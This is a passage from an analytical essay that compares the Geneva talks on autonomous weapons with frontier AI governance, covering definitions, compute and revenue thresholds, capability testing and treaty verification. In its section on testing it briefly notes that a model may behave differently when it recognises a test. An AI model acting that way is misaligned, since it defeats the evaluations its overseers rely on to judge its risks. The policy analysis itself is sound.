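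Few proposals for an AI treaty rely on the CCW. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses it most directly. This complete draft treaty, under which the parties would neither develop nor deploy superintelligence "by any means", cites precedents for each article. As a precedent for stopping a dangerous new technology before it arrives, it cites the CCW's Protocol IV on blinding lasers and quotes the ban on transferring such weapons. But Protocol IV prohibits only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, so a state may still develop them in a laboratory. The protocol is a good precedent for acting early, as the non-aligned states argued in 2017, but a poor one for a ban on development, which is the draft's main aim.

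Other authors draw on precedents outside the CCW. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds researchers drawing on the IAEA, the UN's climate science panel and the physics laboratory CERN, and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties when they discuss military AI. *Governing dual-use technologies*, by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), looks for lessons about AI in five security agreements, none of which is the CCW. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the treaties on ozone, climate and nuclear arms, and the 1922 naval treaty. The red lines campaign took its precedents from agreements on biological weapons and human cloning, according to a press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

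This choice is understandable, since a forum that has not agreed on a new protocol since 2003 is not an obvious model. It also limits how much confusion could have passed from one field to the other. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that separate expert communities discuss different areas of AI governance, which makes direct borrowing even less likely.

Writers who draw a lesson from the CCW often conclude that definitions held up the talks. *Architecture Without an Architect?* gives this explanation, naming the disputes over LAWS and meaningful human control. It appeared a month before the November conference, where states refused to negotiate although they had settled the characterisation. In *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez (2025) made a similar argument about AI, that a red line against some behaviour of AI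 systems is useless until an inspector can tell whether a system is AI. A law that defines AI as software that learns from its users' data misses software that does not learn, and one that covers only explicitly programmed behaviour misses a drone swarm whose simple members do something complicated together.

Their examples are good, and a law that courts must enforce needs such definitions. But the examples are less convincing as an account of how states reach agreement. Negotiators on cluster munitions settled the definition last, and a Geneva delegate who dislikes a rule can delay it by demanding precision. The advice also assumes that the rule has to mention AI, but the CCW's experts found over several years that theirs did not.

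A short text from Uppsala University (2026) suggests a lesson about will and procedure instead. In its account, the fault lies with major powers that blocked inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 and now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. If military AI goes the same way, according to the text, states will report on themselves and each will give itself "an A+". The text also stresses that states in the cluster munitions talks committed to a shared goal before they began and worked to a two-year deadline. No current forum on frontier AI meets either condition.

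### Defining superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This threshold is very high, like the one in the British definition of an autonomous weapon, and it leaves the same loophole. If a company built a system that beat every expert at mathematics, programming and persuasion but still misread simple diagrams, its lawyers could say that it does not outperform people at "essentially all" tasks, and the company could support the ban without changing its work.

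The comparison is not exact. Testers can compare an AI system with people task by task, whereas nobody could test whether a weapon understood its commander's intent. The high bar also fails differently. In Geneva it left existing weapons without rules, while in a ban on development it would apply too late, because a company would know for certain that it had built superintelligence only after building it. Evidently for this reason, the parties to the draft treaty would also put AI chips, chip factories and some less advanced AI under international supervision.

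Governments use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed today's best. Some model always qualifies, so the category is never empty, unlike LAWS under Britain's definition. But a model stops qualifying when better ones appear, even though it is no safer than before.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these terms by using things they can measure. The most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer has extra obligations. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A company can calculate the figure before training begins. For example, ten thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second perform 10¹⁹ a second together, so they would reach the European threshold in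 about twelve days and the Californian one in about four months.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, and a model can become more capable after training if it has more time to reason. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a worse gap involving ESM3, a protein-design model that could make it easier to develop biological weapons. Its makers reported using about a tenth of the operations in the European threshold. The European Commission can add models below the threshold, but only if they are "general-purpose", and the paper concludes that the wording of the Act and the Commission's guidelines together exclude ESM3.

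Frontier AI law came closest to repeating the Geneva mistake when lawmakers treated generality as a sign of danger, as some governments in the weapons talks had treated understanding or learning. As a result, a narrow model with a dangerous ability was not covered. This is a parallel rather than an influence, because nothing suggests that the drafters had autonomous weapons in mind.

Testing what a model can do is more direct. The EU's code asks developers to assess the four default risks, and the leading companies have their own frameworks with thresholds, such as whether a model would help a beginner make a pathogen. This resembles the ICRC's functional definition because both focus on what the system does. But testers find only the abilities they manage to draw out, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and developers usually test their own products. Simmons-Edler and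 colleagues describe a military version of the problem, in which a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and nobody finds out until someone tries it there.

California also considers the developer's size, placing its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork and is easy to check in company accounts, but it doesn't measure anything about the model. A laboratory with billions from investors and few customers avoids the heaviest duties, and a state laboratory may have no revenue at all, so the threshold would be nearly useless in a treaty.

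Compute and revenue are best used to decide which developers have to test and report, and tests can then show which models need restrictions. UNIDIR had similarly advised the GGE in 2017 to define a broad category separately from the rules. Lawmakers did this for frontier AI within a few years, though there is no evidence that they learned it from the Geneva talks. Their task was easier because a company in the category has to file some reports, whereas an army in 2017 might have had to give up its air defences.

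### Limits of the comparison

Under the CCW, states negotiate limits on their own armed forces, so the regulators also use the weapons, and decisions require consensus among 128 parties. Frontier AI comes mostly from companies, which a government can regulate by ordinary law without anyone else's consent, as California did through a vote in its legislature.

The number of developers also matters. Dozens of states and many small firms can build a loitering munition, but only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can train a frontier model. An agreement on frontier training would therefore need very few signatories, but each would be indispensable. Norway and its partners could ban cluster munitions without the great powers and still shame others into using fewer. In contrast, even if every middle power renounced superintelligence, that would have little effect on the companies trying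 to build it.

Checking compliance should be easier as well, at least before a model exists. An inspector cannot see whether a Kargu-2's operator has switched on its autonomous mode, but large training runs need buildings full of specialised chips, which few firms make, and a lot of electricity. For this reason, Wasil and colleagues, among others, look to the IAEA's inspections, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests strict oversight above a compute threshold. The advantage shrinks once training is over, because anyone can copy the finished weights onto a few disks. Cheaper training methods would also reduce it by making the buildings smaller.

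Governments' interests also differ between autonomous weapons and frontier AI. An army has a reason to keep an autonomous weapon that works, because it does what its owner wants. No government wants an AI system that nobody controls, but governments do want the most powerful systems they can still control, and they may disagree about where that limit is.

Even so, the politics of frontier AI in 2025 and 2026 looked similar to those of the weapons talks. In September 2025, the United States argued in the Security Council that centralised control and global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. The next day, it stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue. It later opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons with different arguments. Neither position depends on what "autonomous" or "general" means. SIPRI's researchers had warned that moving the weapons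 talks out of the CCW might not free them from the geopolitical constraints they faced there, and that warning applies at least as well to talks on frontier AI.

Even if such talks produced an agreement with inspections, the third row of the table would not change. An inspector who counted chips could learn that a country had trained a very large model, but not whether its army was using that model to choose targets.
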